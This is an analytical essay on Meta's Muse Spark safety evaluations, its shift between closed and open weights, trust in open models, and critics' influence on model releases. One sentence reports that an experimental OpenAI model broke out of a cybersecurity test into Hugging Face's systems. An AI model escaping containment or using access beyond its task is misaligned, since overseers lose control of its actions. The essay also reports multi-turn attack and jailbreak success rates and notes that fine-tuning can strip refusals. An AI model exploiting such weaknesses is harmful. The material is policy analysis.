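Meta assigns the first rating before it adds safeguards. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, concluded that Muse Spark had probably reached "high" in chemistry and biology. The model did well enough on the tests that Meta could not rule out a material contribution to one of the scenarios. Meta treats that as sufficient for the higher rating, although the tests did not show that the model would enable someone to build a weapon. The report rated the other two dangers "moderate or lower". In cybersecurity, for example, Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in the Cybench test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%.

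Meta then added three kinds of safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. It made the model refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter people who kept trying, and monitored behaviour over longer periods for signs of a serious threat. With these in place, it judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model inside Meta AI, its own assistant.

### Why the April result did not cover an open release

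An open release would have removed the detection and monitoring, which run on Meta's computers, and left the refusals exposed to fine-tuning.

Muse Spark gave a safe response to 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of dangerous questions about biology, and to 99.4% in a similar test about chemical agents. But Meta tested its complete service, which can include protections outside the weights, so the figures do not show how often a downloaded copy would refuse, even before anyone retrained it.

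Muse Spark did less well on some other tests. An attacking program that adapted its approach over several turns of conversation got it to break Meta's content rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. A team of outside testers also found a handful of prompts that got past the safeguards. Meta fixed most of these weaknesses in Meta AI before the launch.

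Meta also tested Muse Spark as an agent, meaning a model that uses other programs to carry out a task in several steps. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, it complied with 26.0% of requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of Meta's agent tests assumed that users could connect the model to outside tools. Meta AI did not yet allow this, so Meta described the tests as a baseline for the future, but people who download a model can connect it to any tools they like.

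Under the framework, an open release has to pass harder tests because Meta must assume that attackers can train the model further, while attackers of a closed model are assumed only to send prompts. Before releasing weights, Meta must itself train the model in the relevant field, such as biology, to estimate how capable anyone could make it.

The difference matters for Meta's own standard on refusals. In the framework's example of an acceptable result, a model responds safely to at least 80% of BioTIER questions in ordinary use and at least 40% under typical attacks. Muse Spark scored well above 80% in ordinary use as part of Meta AI. A copy that someone has retrained to answer everything would miss both thresholds, so a high-risk model could pass only if its safety training survived such retraining.

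In May Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release, and the April results support his view. The framework gives him and the director of alignment and risk the power to approve a release.

### Did comparable open models already exist?

One set of results in the April report complicates the safety explanation. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models, labelled only A, B and C, on tests of whether they could help someone overcome obstacles to making a weapon. Higher scores mean a more capable model.

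| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three tests. Anyone could already download Model A, so opening Muse Spark may have added little risk, except perhaps in chemistry. However, a few test scores can miss differences that would matter to a real attacker.

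Meta's framework covers catastrophes that would be impossible with existing tools if general-purpose AI were unavailable. When reviewers judge a model's remaining risk, they may consider results from similar models. But the risk it adds beyond those models (its marginal risk) is not decisive, so a dangerous open model from another company does not automatically make Meta's own model acceptable.

People who think Meta closed Muse Spark mainly for profit can cite model A to argue that an open release would have added little danger. Meta's defenders can answer that it followed its own rule even though a competitor had been less careful. The published results are compatible with both views.

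### August 2026: a small open model and a large promise

On 10 August Meta released a small model called Muse Glimmer. A user called arpecious reproduced Meta's model card in *Optime 30B* to accompany a modified copy of the model. In the card, Meta describes Glimmer as "distilled" from Muse Spark. Distillation means training a model on the output of another, usually larger one, so that it acquires some of the same abilities.

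Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), the weights were to follow within a few weeks.

Zuckerberg explained the change the same day in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,000 words. He mainly argued that powerful AI is safest when many people have it. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, he argued, a single owner of a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, while wide access would let everyone find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

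The analogy works best where attackers and defenders use the same skill, as in court. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen does not immediately protect everyone else from it. Zuckerberg acknowledged that biology calls for "additional humility", but pointed out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster, and said that Meta should change its strategy if examples of harm appeared. Such a change would affect only future releases.

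The argument also supports wide access more directly than open weights. A cheap or free service can give billions of people access to a model, and Zuckerberg promises one in the essay. To argue from wide access to open weights, he needs a further claim, such as that people don't really control a model if a company can change it or cut off their access.

Zuckerberg does not mention the April rating or Wang's May statement in the essay. He wrote that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". This suggests that Meta had paused for organisational reasons, whereas Wang had described the model itself as unsuitable. Both may be true, but only Wang's reason implies that something about the model had to change before Meta could publish it.

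### Politics and reputation

The politics had also changed since 2023, when senators criticised Meta for letting its weights leak. By 2026 many people in Washington worried that the world would come to depend on Chinese open models, and Fortune reported that Zuckerberg's publicity campaign emphasised competition with Chinese developers. In the essay he argued that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI.

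Zuckerberg also wanted fewer restrictions on training data in the United States and for the law to allow distillation. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying at the time for help against large-scale distillation of their models. An American company that publishes strong models can make these requests more convincingly than one that keeps everything closed. But Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models, which a company that only wanted protection from Chinese competitors would probably have favoured.

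Patience also sees a commercial purpose, and calls Meta's open models a way to distribute its AI on hardware that Meta does not control. The October release fits this view, because Meta advertised it as a model for Apple's desktop computers. Zuckerberg raised a related concern in 2024, when he complained that Apple controlled Meta's access to phone users. It is less obvious how Meta would make money from a free model on someone else's computer, since it cannot show advertisements there unless people also use its apps.

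The open releases may also have helped repair relations with developers who felt abandoned in April, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the political and commercial motives, which Zuckerberg described himself.

### What changed before the October release?

Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, more than nine weeks after the promise. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. Meta said in the announcement that, after its additional safety training, the model had "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and met the thresholds for release.

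These statements do not explain how Meta overcame the April problem. Under the rules at the time, a later version could qualify in three main ways.

First, the model could have become less capable in chemistry and biology. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, or train the model until it can no longer reproduce it. Meta mentioned only "safety post-training", which usually makes a model less willing to answer but leaves most of its knowledge in place. The Muse models were also becoming more capable overall, so they were unlikely to have become less capable in these fields by accident.

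Second, the safety training could have become much harder to remove. To show this, Meta would have to retrain the model as an attacker would, on examples of compliance and material on biology, and then report how much dangerous help the altered copy gave and how much computing power the attack required. Meta's announcement did not mention any tests of altered copies. This kind of retraining, called fine-tuning, is also routine. PyTorch, the software project whose tools Meta recommends for customising the model, supported fine-tuning of Muse Spark Open from the first day.

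Third, Meta could have changed its assessment or its rules. New tests might have led it to conclude that the April rating was too cautious. The April document was called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, but in October Meta referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The new name alone is weak evidence that the rules changed, since Meta had already renamed them once. But Meta had announced in its August essay that its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases, so the criteria may have changed along with the name.

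If the model had lost its dangerous knowledge, or if its safeguards could withstand determined retraining, the release would show progress on the problem Wang identified. But if Meta mainly decided to accept more risk, the downloaded model could be about as dangerous as the one he had considered unsuitable.

Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said that a full evaluation report would be "available soon", so people began to download the weights before the full report was out. Earlier reports had covered each new closed version. In June, for example, Meta (2026) had found the existing safeguards still adequate for Muse Spark Contemplating, a variant of the first model. But that finding was again about a model inside Meta AI.

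The April framework requires a report "in a timely manner" and a prompt update when a closed model becomes open. A short delay may satisfy that wording, but after an open release Meta can no longer withdraw the model in response to criticism of its tests. Companies such as Unsloth have published their own converted copies (*Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*).

### The licence and the models Meta kept

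The Muse Model License lets "many developers" use Muse Spark Open for free, which implies that others must pay or reach an agreement with Meta. As with the Llama 2 licence, the terms matter most to large businesses. These terms suggest that Meta still saw commercial value in the model and wanted to keep some of it.

By October, however, version 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Meta had launched version 1.3 on 2 September. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether it would publish that version's weights. Three days before the open release, Meta introduced two stronger models in the Muse Wonder series. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), they were its most capable models, and developers could use them through its API.

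Customers who wanted Meta's best model therefore still had to go to Meta. The company gave up less by publishing version 1.2 in October than it would have in April, when Muse Spark was its only new model. This is the strongest evidence for the commercial explanation, because it accounts for both the timing of the release and the choice of model. It does not rule out a safety motive, since the extra safety training also took time.

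*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary and that Wang cited security and performance when discussing the company's approach. Keeping Wonder closed is consistent with both a safety motive and a commercial one, as was keeping Muse Spark closed in April.

It fits Zuckerberg's philosophy less well. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, calls him an "AI accelerationist" and presents the new models as a setback for proposals that the leading developers slow down together. Zuckerberg argued in August that wide distribution makes powerful AI safer, which should apply most strongly to the most powerful model. He could answer that Wonder is already widely available as a service, but so was Muse Spark before October, so this does not explain why Meta published only Muse Spark's weights.

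## Do users trust a model more when its weights are public?

Public weights do not seem to make consumers trust a model more, and few consumers would notice whether the weights are public. Public weights matter more to businesses, mainly because a business with its own copy has less need to trust the developer. This helps explain why Chinese models are popular with developers even in countries where many people distrust Chinese companies.

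### Three kinds of trust

One kind of trust is the belief that a company will keep its promises and handle people's data responsibly. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) argues that openness builds this kind of trust because outsiders can check a developer's claims. A company with a poor reputation might therefore release weights to show that it has nothing to hide.

Trust can also mean expecting the model itself to answer accurately and behave as described, whoever made it. Independent tests are especially valuable to a distrusted company because customers will discount its own published results.

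Finally, users may not need to trust the company. If a hospital runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers, patient records never reach Alibaba, so Alibaba's privacy policy hardly matters. This gives a distrusted company its clearest reason to release weights. Suppose ten hospitals want a model and eight refuse to send records to its developer. If the model stays closed, the developer can sell access to at most two. If the developer publishes the weights, it risks losing the income from those two, but the other eight can use the model. In the release inequality, A (the profit from access that the company gives up) is small because most of these hospitals would never have bought access.

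A company with many consumers risks more by releasing weights than a start-up with no consumer product. If criminals use a modified copy for fraud, journalists will name the developer, which cannot switch the copy off. People who use the company's chat app get the same app whether or not the weights are public, so they have little reason to reward the release. Meta is widely distrusted, which gives it a reason to release weights, but it also depends on consumers.

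### What consumers think of open and closed developers

Americans have little confidence in AI companies in general. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people in late 2025 through the polling company YouGov. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts.

Another polling company, Morning Consult, asks Americans whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. The table uses the March and April 2026 results from *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) and combines "a lot" with "some" and "not much" with "not at all".

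| Brand | Weights of its main models | Trust | Distrust | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Closed | 38% | 15% | 47% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 32% | 23% | 44% |
| Meta AI | Open until 8 April | 38% | 30% | 32% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 17% | 9% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 16% | 16% | 68% |

Meta AI and DeepSeek have the most distrust relative to trust. Meta AI's net trust also fell by 5 points in the year to April 2026, although Meta published the weights of its main models for almost all of that time. But the figures don't isolate the effect of openness. Meta's record with Facebook and DeepSeek's Chinese origin probably influenced the answers, and both brands might have done worse with closed models. The question also measured only attitudes and did not mention weights.

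*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Of the people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher, although Anthropic publishes no weights. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users and 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Using an assistant may build trust, or people may choose one they already trust.

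Zou also estimated how much users would pay for privacy. Each person made six choices between imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company treated conversations. The choices implied that people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the company from training on them. For highly sensitive tasks, the estimate for avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

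Running a model on a home computer offers both protections, because the developer never receives the conversation. But the purchases in the experiment were hypothetical, and only 18% of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant was trained on their conversations, and people who don't know that are unlikely to know whether a model's weights are public. Public weights also don't protect someone who uses the developer's own app. For example, anyone can download DeepSeek's model, but its app still sends conversations to DeepSeek.

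### Experiments on openness and related information

None of these surveys tested the effect of openness on trust. To do so, researchers could describe the same model to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one group that the weights are public, and compare their trust. Experiments on other kinds of information give some idea of what they might find.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, people evaluated hypothetical medical AI systems. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital group, each increased preference for a system by about 11 percentage points. Certification by a local hospital increased it by about 8 points. People also preferred a system trained on data representative of the US population, by about 12 points over one with no information about its data. But when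 they learned that the data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy patients, they liked the system no better than one with no information. If releasing weights also helps only when it reveals something favorable, it may do less for public trust than a good result from an institution people already respect.

*The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025) tested whether people would share data with transparent and opaque systems in imaginary scenarios. People who trusted AI more were more willing to share, with an estimated effect of 0.49 for the transparent system and 0.24 for the opaque one. Transparency may therefore do more to encourage people who already trust AI than to persuade sceptics, although the estimate for the opaque system was statistically uncertain. The experiment measured only intentions, and explaining how a system works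 is different from publishing its weights.

Technical users are more enthusiastic about openness. In *I inherently just trust that it works* (2024), a study of software that protects personal data in statistics, most participants felt that open-source code helped them trust the software, and many wanted to check the code themselves. Some also relied on the reputation of an institution, such as Harvard, which backed one of the tools. This trust may not fully carry over to AI models, because programmers cannot read a model's weights the way they read code.

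### Why businesses want their own copy

Developers at a business often choose its AI model, so they are more likely than consumers to know whether the weights are public. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a global survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Mozilla, which ran the survey with SlashData, found that cost and privacy were developers' top reasons for choosing a model.

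Control over data is the simplest reason to run a model privately. Some businesses are not allowed to send certain records to another company or country. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that 53% of 820 business decision-makers named privacy and security among the top barriers to adopting AI.

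Businesses also worry about depending on one supplier, which can raise prices, retire a model or refuse certain work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

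That July, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in a public letter that open weights help customers avoid being locked in to one supplier. Some signatories have a commercial interest in the argument. Free weights also don't prevent the effect Xu and colleagues describe, in which switching becomes harder with experience.

A third reason is that users can keep a fixed version. Suppose an insurer tests a model on thousands of old claims before letting it sort new ones. If the supplier then updates the model, some results may change, and the insurer has to repeat the tests. If the insurer has its own copy, the weights change only when it decides to replace them. But it also has to notice when a newer version fixes a serious fault, and install it.

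Running a model takes work, and many businesses would rather leave it to a supplier. Among developers who used open models, 51% had put them into regular use in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. They cited deployment, maintenance and infrastructure costs as common problems, while model quality was among the least common.

Among users of open models, the share with a model in production rose only from 53% at small businesses to 57% at large enterprises. Among users of closed models, it rose from 54% to 73%. Large companies have more staff to run a private model and often more confidential data to protect, so if distrust of suppliers were their main concern, the share for open models should rise more steeply with company size.

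### Distrust of Chinese companies

Chinese open-weight models are a good test of whether people will use a model from a company they distrust. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned in 2025 against AI built on "Chinese principles, which include surveillance", according to Route Fifty's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem* (2025). *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy paper from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, notes that the developers are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules, which makes many Americans uneasy.

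Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) measured the effect of a chatbot's stated nationality in *The persuasive power of large language models*, a randomised experiment with 403 American adults. They introduced the same chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to some participants as the American "DiscoveryAI" and to others as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Before talking to it, participants rated how competent they expected it to be, and how likely it was to be honest and care about people.

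The Chinese label made no measurable difference to ratings of competence. It lowered ratings of honesty and care slightly, by 0.26 standard deviations. If one person from each group were picked at random, the person with the "American" chatbot would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. So people can doubt a Chinese company's intentions and still expect its model to work well.

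*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) found that users in China, by contrast, trusted DeepSeek more than ChatGPT. The estimated advantage was 0.131 for emotional trust and only 0.041 for trust based on technical judgement. DeepSeek's models are open, unlike ChatGPT's leading models, but DeepSeek is also the domestic company, so the comparison cannot show that openness caused the higher trust.

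### Adoption of Chinese models

Despite this distrust, developers use Chinese models heavily. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025, then extended their lead. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, 2.6 times Meta's total. Developers added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of that year.

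Derivatives can be finished products or quick experiments. An earlier Hugging Face table listed 134,553 derivatives of Qwen, including 94,320 adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour), 28,908 fine-tuned models and 9,564 compressed copies. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one program may fetch the same file many times. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads.

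OpenRouter's ranking measures actual use more closely because it counts the text that models process. Hall reports that seven of the ten most-used models there in August were Chinese and open-weight. Neither this ranking nor the number of derivatives separates users in China from users abroad. But the Manhattan Institute describes Chinese developers as the global default for open-weight models, and says cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can offer the models to their customers.

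The institute attributes the models' popularity largely to price, which competition between hosts pushes down towards the cost of computing. An American business can use Qwen cheaply through an American host without dealing with Alibaba, so its choice of Qwen is not evidence that it trusts Alibaba.

Openness and a low price do not guarantee adoption either. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that Qwen, and to a lesser extent DeepSeek, dominated in 2025, while developers made little use of newer Chinese competitors such as Z.ai and Moonshot. Few American consumers use DeepSeek's own assistant. In Zou's survey, 9.7% had used it in the past month and 0.6% used it as their main assistant, though fewer than half had heard of it.

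Government restrictions affect the hosted service and the downloaded model differently. A rule against processing data abroad may prevent a bank from using Alibaba's servers in China, but the bank can still run Qwen on servers in its own country. Proposed outright bans on Chinese models would remove that option.

### What running a model locally does and does not solve

A local copy keeps data away from the developer, and it continues to work if the developer closes its service or changes its terms, or if relations between the user's and developer's countries break down. A business that rents an open model from a hosting company gets less protection, because the host receives the data. The business must trust the host instead of the developer, which may be easier if it already uses that host.

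The software around the model can still leak information. The weights cannot send anything over the internet by themselves, but an agent with access to files and a network connection can. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, thinks much of the danger lies in this software. The business has to secure its own computers and limit what the agent can reach.

Moving a model to another computer also doesn't change what it learned in training. If a model avoids certain political subjects or writes insecure code, the local copy does the same, and hidden behaviours are even harder to find. A local model can also influence its users. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants moved about 10 points on a 100-point scale towards the position the chatbot argued for, and the Chinese label made no significant difference.

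## How do critics influence what gets released?

Some critics want large AI companies to publish more models, with more information and fewer conditions. Others want them to hold models back, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Both groups have influenced public demonstrations, timetables and labels, but have had much less effect on weights that people could already download.

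### The case for more openness

Openness advocates most often cite the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI as their standard. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists the four freedoms the definition guarantees to everyone: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes.

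The initiative objected to Meta's licences before it wrote this definition. In July 2023, its *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* welcomed wider access to Llama 2 but asked Meta to stop calling the model "open source". The older definition, for software, forbids licences that discriminate against people, groups or fields of work, but Meta's licence banned some uses and required the company's largest competitors to ask for permission. In 2025, the initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* made the same objection to Llama 3 and added that newer licences excluded people in the European Union.

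The initiative accused Meta of "open washing", which means claiming credit for openness without giving people the freedoms that the word implies. The open source label can mislead customers. A business may build a product on a model it believes is open source and only later discover that it needs Meta's permission.

A licence condition that reassures safety critics, such as a ban on use for weapons, can disqualify a model as open source, because people must be free to use an open source model for any purpose. Some openness advocates are less strict. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, for example, includes ethical use in its own definition, as *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) points out.

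Another argument for openness is that it keeps a few companies from having too much power. On the day Zuckerberg published his August 2026 essay, the American digital-rights group Fight for the Future (2026) agreed with him that everyone needs capable open-source AI. It argued that people will need it to understand and counter AI that attacks voting systems or manipulates and profiles them. If only a few companies have the best models, everyone else depends on them for protection.

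But Fight for the Future did not trust Meta's motives. It suspected the company of copying Google's strategy with the Android phone operating system, which was to win the market with free software and then add parts that Google controlled. If everyone used AI designed by Meta, the group said, "then we will have lost", even if the system were fully open source.

These critics had little visible effect on Llama, whose licence stayed restrictive through Llama 4. Meta later moved somewhat closer to their position. It released the small Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which the Open Source Initiative accepts, and called Muse Spark Open "open-weight" in the title of its announcement. Competition may explain the choice of Apache 2.0 just as well as criticism does, since Alibaba already used Apache terms for small models.

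Users also put little pressure on Meta to meet the formal definition. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own computers, and found that members judged openness mainly by what they could do with a model. They still found weights with a restrictive licence useful.

### The case for holding models back

Safety critics favour waiting when the possible harm is severe and the developer is unsure how likely it is, because a release is permanent. If a company waits six months and finds no serious danger, people lose six months of benefits, whereas a dangerous use discovered after release remains a threat for as long as people keep copies of the model.

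The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued for caution early in the debate over GPT-2. It said that fake media had never been easier to produce, and that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered misuse before release.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gave the main reply. It argued that withholding GPT-2 would not keep the technology from powerful organisations, which could build a similar model themselves, but would stop independent researchers from studying the risks. The disagreement therefore depends on how soon others can match a model and whether anyone uses the delay to prepare.

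Some safety groups put public pressure on companies. In September 2023, protesters outside Meta's San Francisco office called its releases "irreversible proliferation". In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave Meta an F in its first AI Safety Index, which grades developers on their safety practices. The highest grade was a C, for Anthropic. Meta released Llama 3.1 after the protest and Llama 4 after the grade, as it had released Llama 2 after the senators' letter about LLaMA.

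### Four cases

| Model | What the company held back or withdrew | What people could still use | Did criticism cause the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | The larger versions, for up to nine months | The smallest version | No, but it may have influenced the later releases |
| Galactica (Meta, 2022) | The public demo | The model itself | Almost certainly |
| WizardLM-2 (Microsoft, 2024) | The official download | Copies that others had made | No, the team had missed an internal test |
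| Gemma (Google, 2025) | Access through the AI Studio website | The API and the downloadable weights | Very probably |

#### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a smaller version with 124 million weights. It also kept the training data and training code private. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to give them time to discuss the consequences first.

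MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. EFF complained that OpenAI had let journalists try the model but not academics, and had published a list of dangers without a rigorous assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it. EFF argued that no manufacturer can fix society's vulnerability to fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication.

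In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It published a version with 355 million weights and shared larger ones with selected partners. It released a version with 774 million weights in August and the full model in November. OpenAI's August report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the February release as the first stage, though at the time the company had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

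The change in May brought OpenAI closer to EFF's demand for academic access, so critics may have influenced that change. OpenAI gave other reasons for the full release. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had also asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07.

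OpenAI cited the small difference between its two largest models as a reason to publish the full one. The step looked small partly because OpenAI had already published the second-largest model itself. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than that model, but 0.84 points higher than the one released in May. OpenAI published the full model even though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

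A staged release also requires the company to keep the unreleased files secure. In 2022 the start-up Stability AI tried to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

#### Galactica

Meta launched Galactica, a language model trained on scientific literature, with a public demo in November 2022. Scientists soon posted articles it had written that contained invented findings. Vice reported that some of its false citations named real researchers. Other critics complained that it returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", apparently because of its filters.

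Meta took the demo down within three days. Its public statement thanked people for their feedback and did not mention the false articles (*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, 2022). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded more directly in a post, saying that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing" the demo and asking whether the critics were happy (quoted in Hasnain, 2022). His response and the timing make it very likely that criticism caused the withdrawal.

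Meta took down the Galactica demo but did not withdraw the model. It said that researchers could still obtain it, and *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) reported that the code was still available to anyone. Removing the demo protected casual users from false answers and Meta from more embarrassing screenshots, but it did little to stop someone who wanted to produce fake papers.

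A year later Ross Taylor, who had worked on Galactica, said the eight-person team had been overstretched and had released the demo "without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023). His account suggests that ordinary testing could have prevented much of the trouble.

#### WizardLM-2

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Asia published the weights of WizardLM-2 and deleted them a few hours later. The team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces insults, threats and similar text. According to a report quoted by Slashdot, Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication.

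Microsoft therefore enforced its own rule rather than giving in to a campaign. Fear of criticism may be one reason companies adopt such rules, although Microsoft said it and OpenAI had set up a joint board in 2021 because they expected to need safety reviews.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere before Microsoft deleted it, so in practice nobody could remove it from the internet. The withdrawal even attracted users. The hosting company OctoAI, which kept offering the model, described a surge of interest from people who assumed it must be toxic.

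#### Gemma

On 30 October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Someone had asked Google's Gemma model whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape. The model described an invented relationship with a state trooper that involved "non-consensual acts" and supplied links to news articles that did not exist. Blackburn (2025) called this defamation, accused Google of bias against conservatives and told the company to shut the model down until the company could control it.

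Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, within hours of the letter's publication. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, noted that the company was vague about its reasons, but the timing strongly suggests that the complaint prompted the removal. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and anyone with the weights could run it.

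Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied and wrote a second letter, quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She pointed out that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She also argued that Google knew how to prevent the false accusation, because its Gemini did not make it.

In *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, Castro (2025) defended Google, reporting that only the smallest version of Gemma 3, with one billion weights, gave the false answer, and that it gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators. This is good evidence against deliberate political bias, but it also means the fault affected more people than Blackburn's complaint suggested.

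### Do people judge large companies more harshly?

Executives at large companies have often said that start-ups can take more risks. In December 2022, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur. Billions of people relied on Google's search engine, while ChatGPT had just reached one million users. The following month, LeCun wrote that established companies had "more to lose than cash-hungry startups", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*.

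Both men had a motive for saying this, since it explained why their companies had fallen behind. In 2025 Pichai also gave a simpler reason for the delay. He told an audience that Google's chatbot had still had many problems, according to NDTV.

Galactica is usually compared with ChatGPT. Both wrote fluent falsehoods, but Meta withdrew the Galactica demo, while ChatGPT, which appeared two weeks later, stayed online. Besides the difference in company size, LeCun had promised that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", and invented references are a worse fault in a tool for scientists than in a general chatbot.

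WizardLM-2 allows a closer comparison, because Microsoft's team made it by fine-tuning a model from the French start-up Mistral. OctoAI had both models tested for toxicity. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 and Mistral's original scored 89.46, with higher scores meaning less toxic output. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, the less toxic of the two, while Mistral left its model online. But Mistral's was a base model, which people expect to be less polished, and Microsoft acted on an internal rule. The case suggests that a large company may hold itself to a stricter procedure, but it doesn't suggest that the public holds large companies to a stricter one.

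Research on other industries offers some support for the executives' claim. *Why Do Small Brands Get Better Reviews?* (Klostermann, Flaswinkel and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews and social media posts about thousands of companies. Larger companies received worse ratings even when their products were just as good. The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A, for example, averaged 3.36 stars, but the researchers estimated that it would average 4.06 without the effect of its size. They found that customers feel more empathy for small businesses and are keener to help them with a good review.

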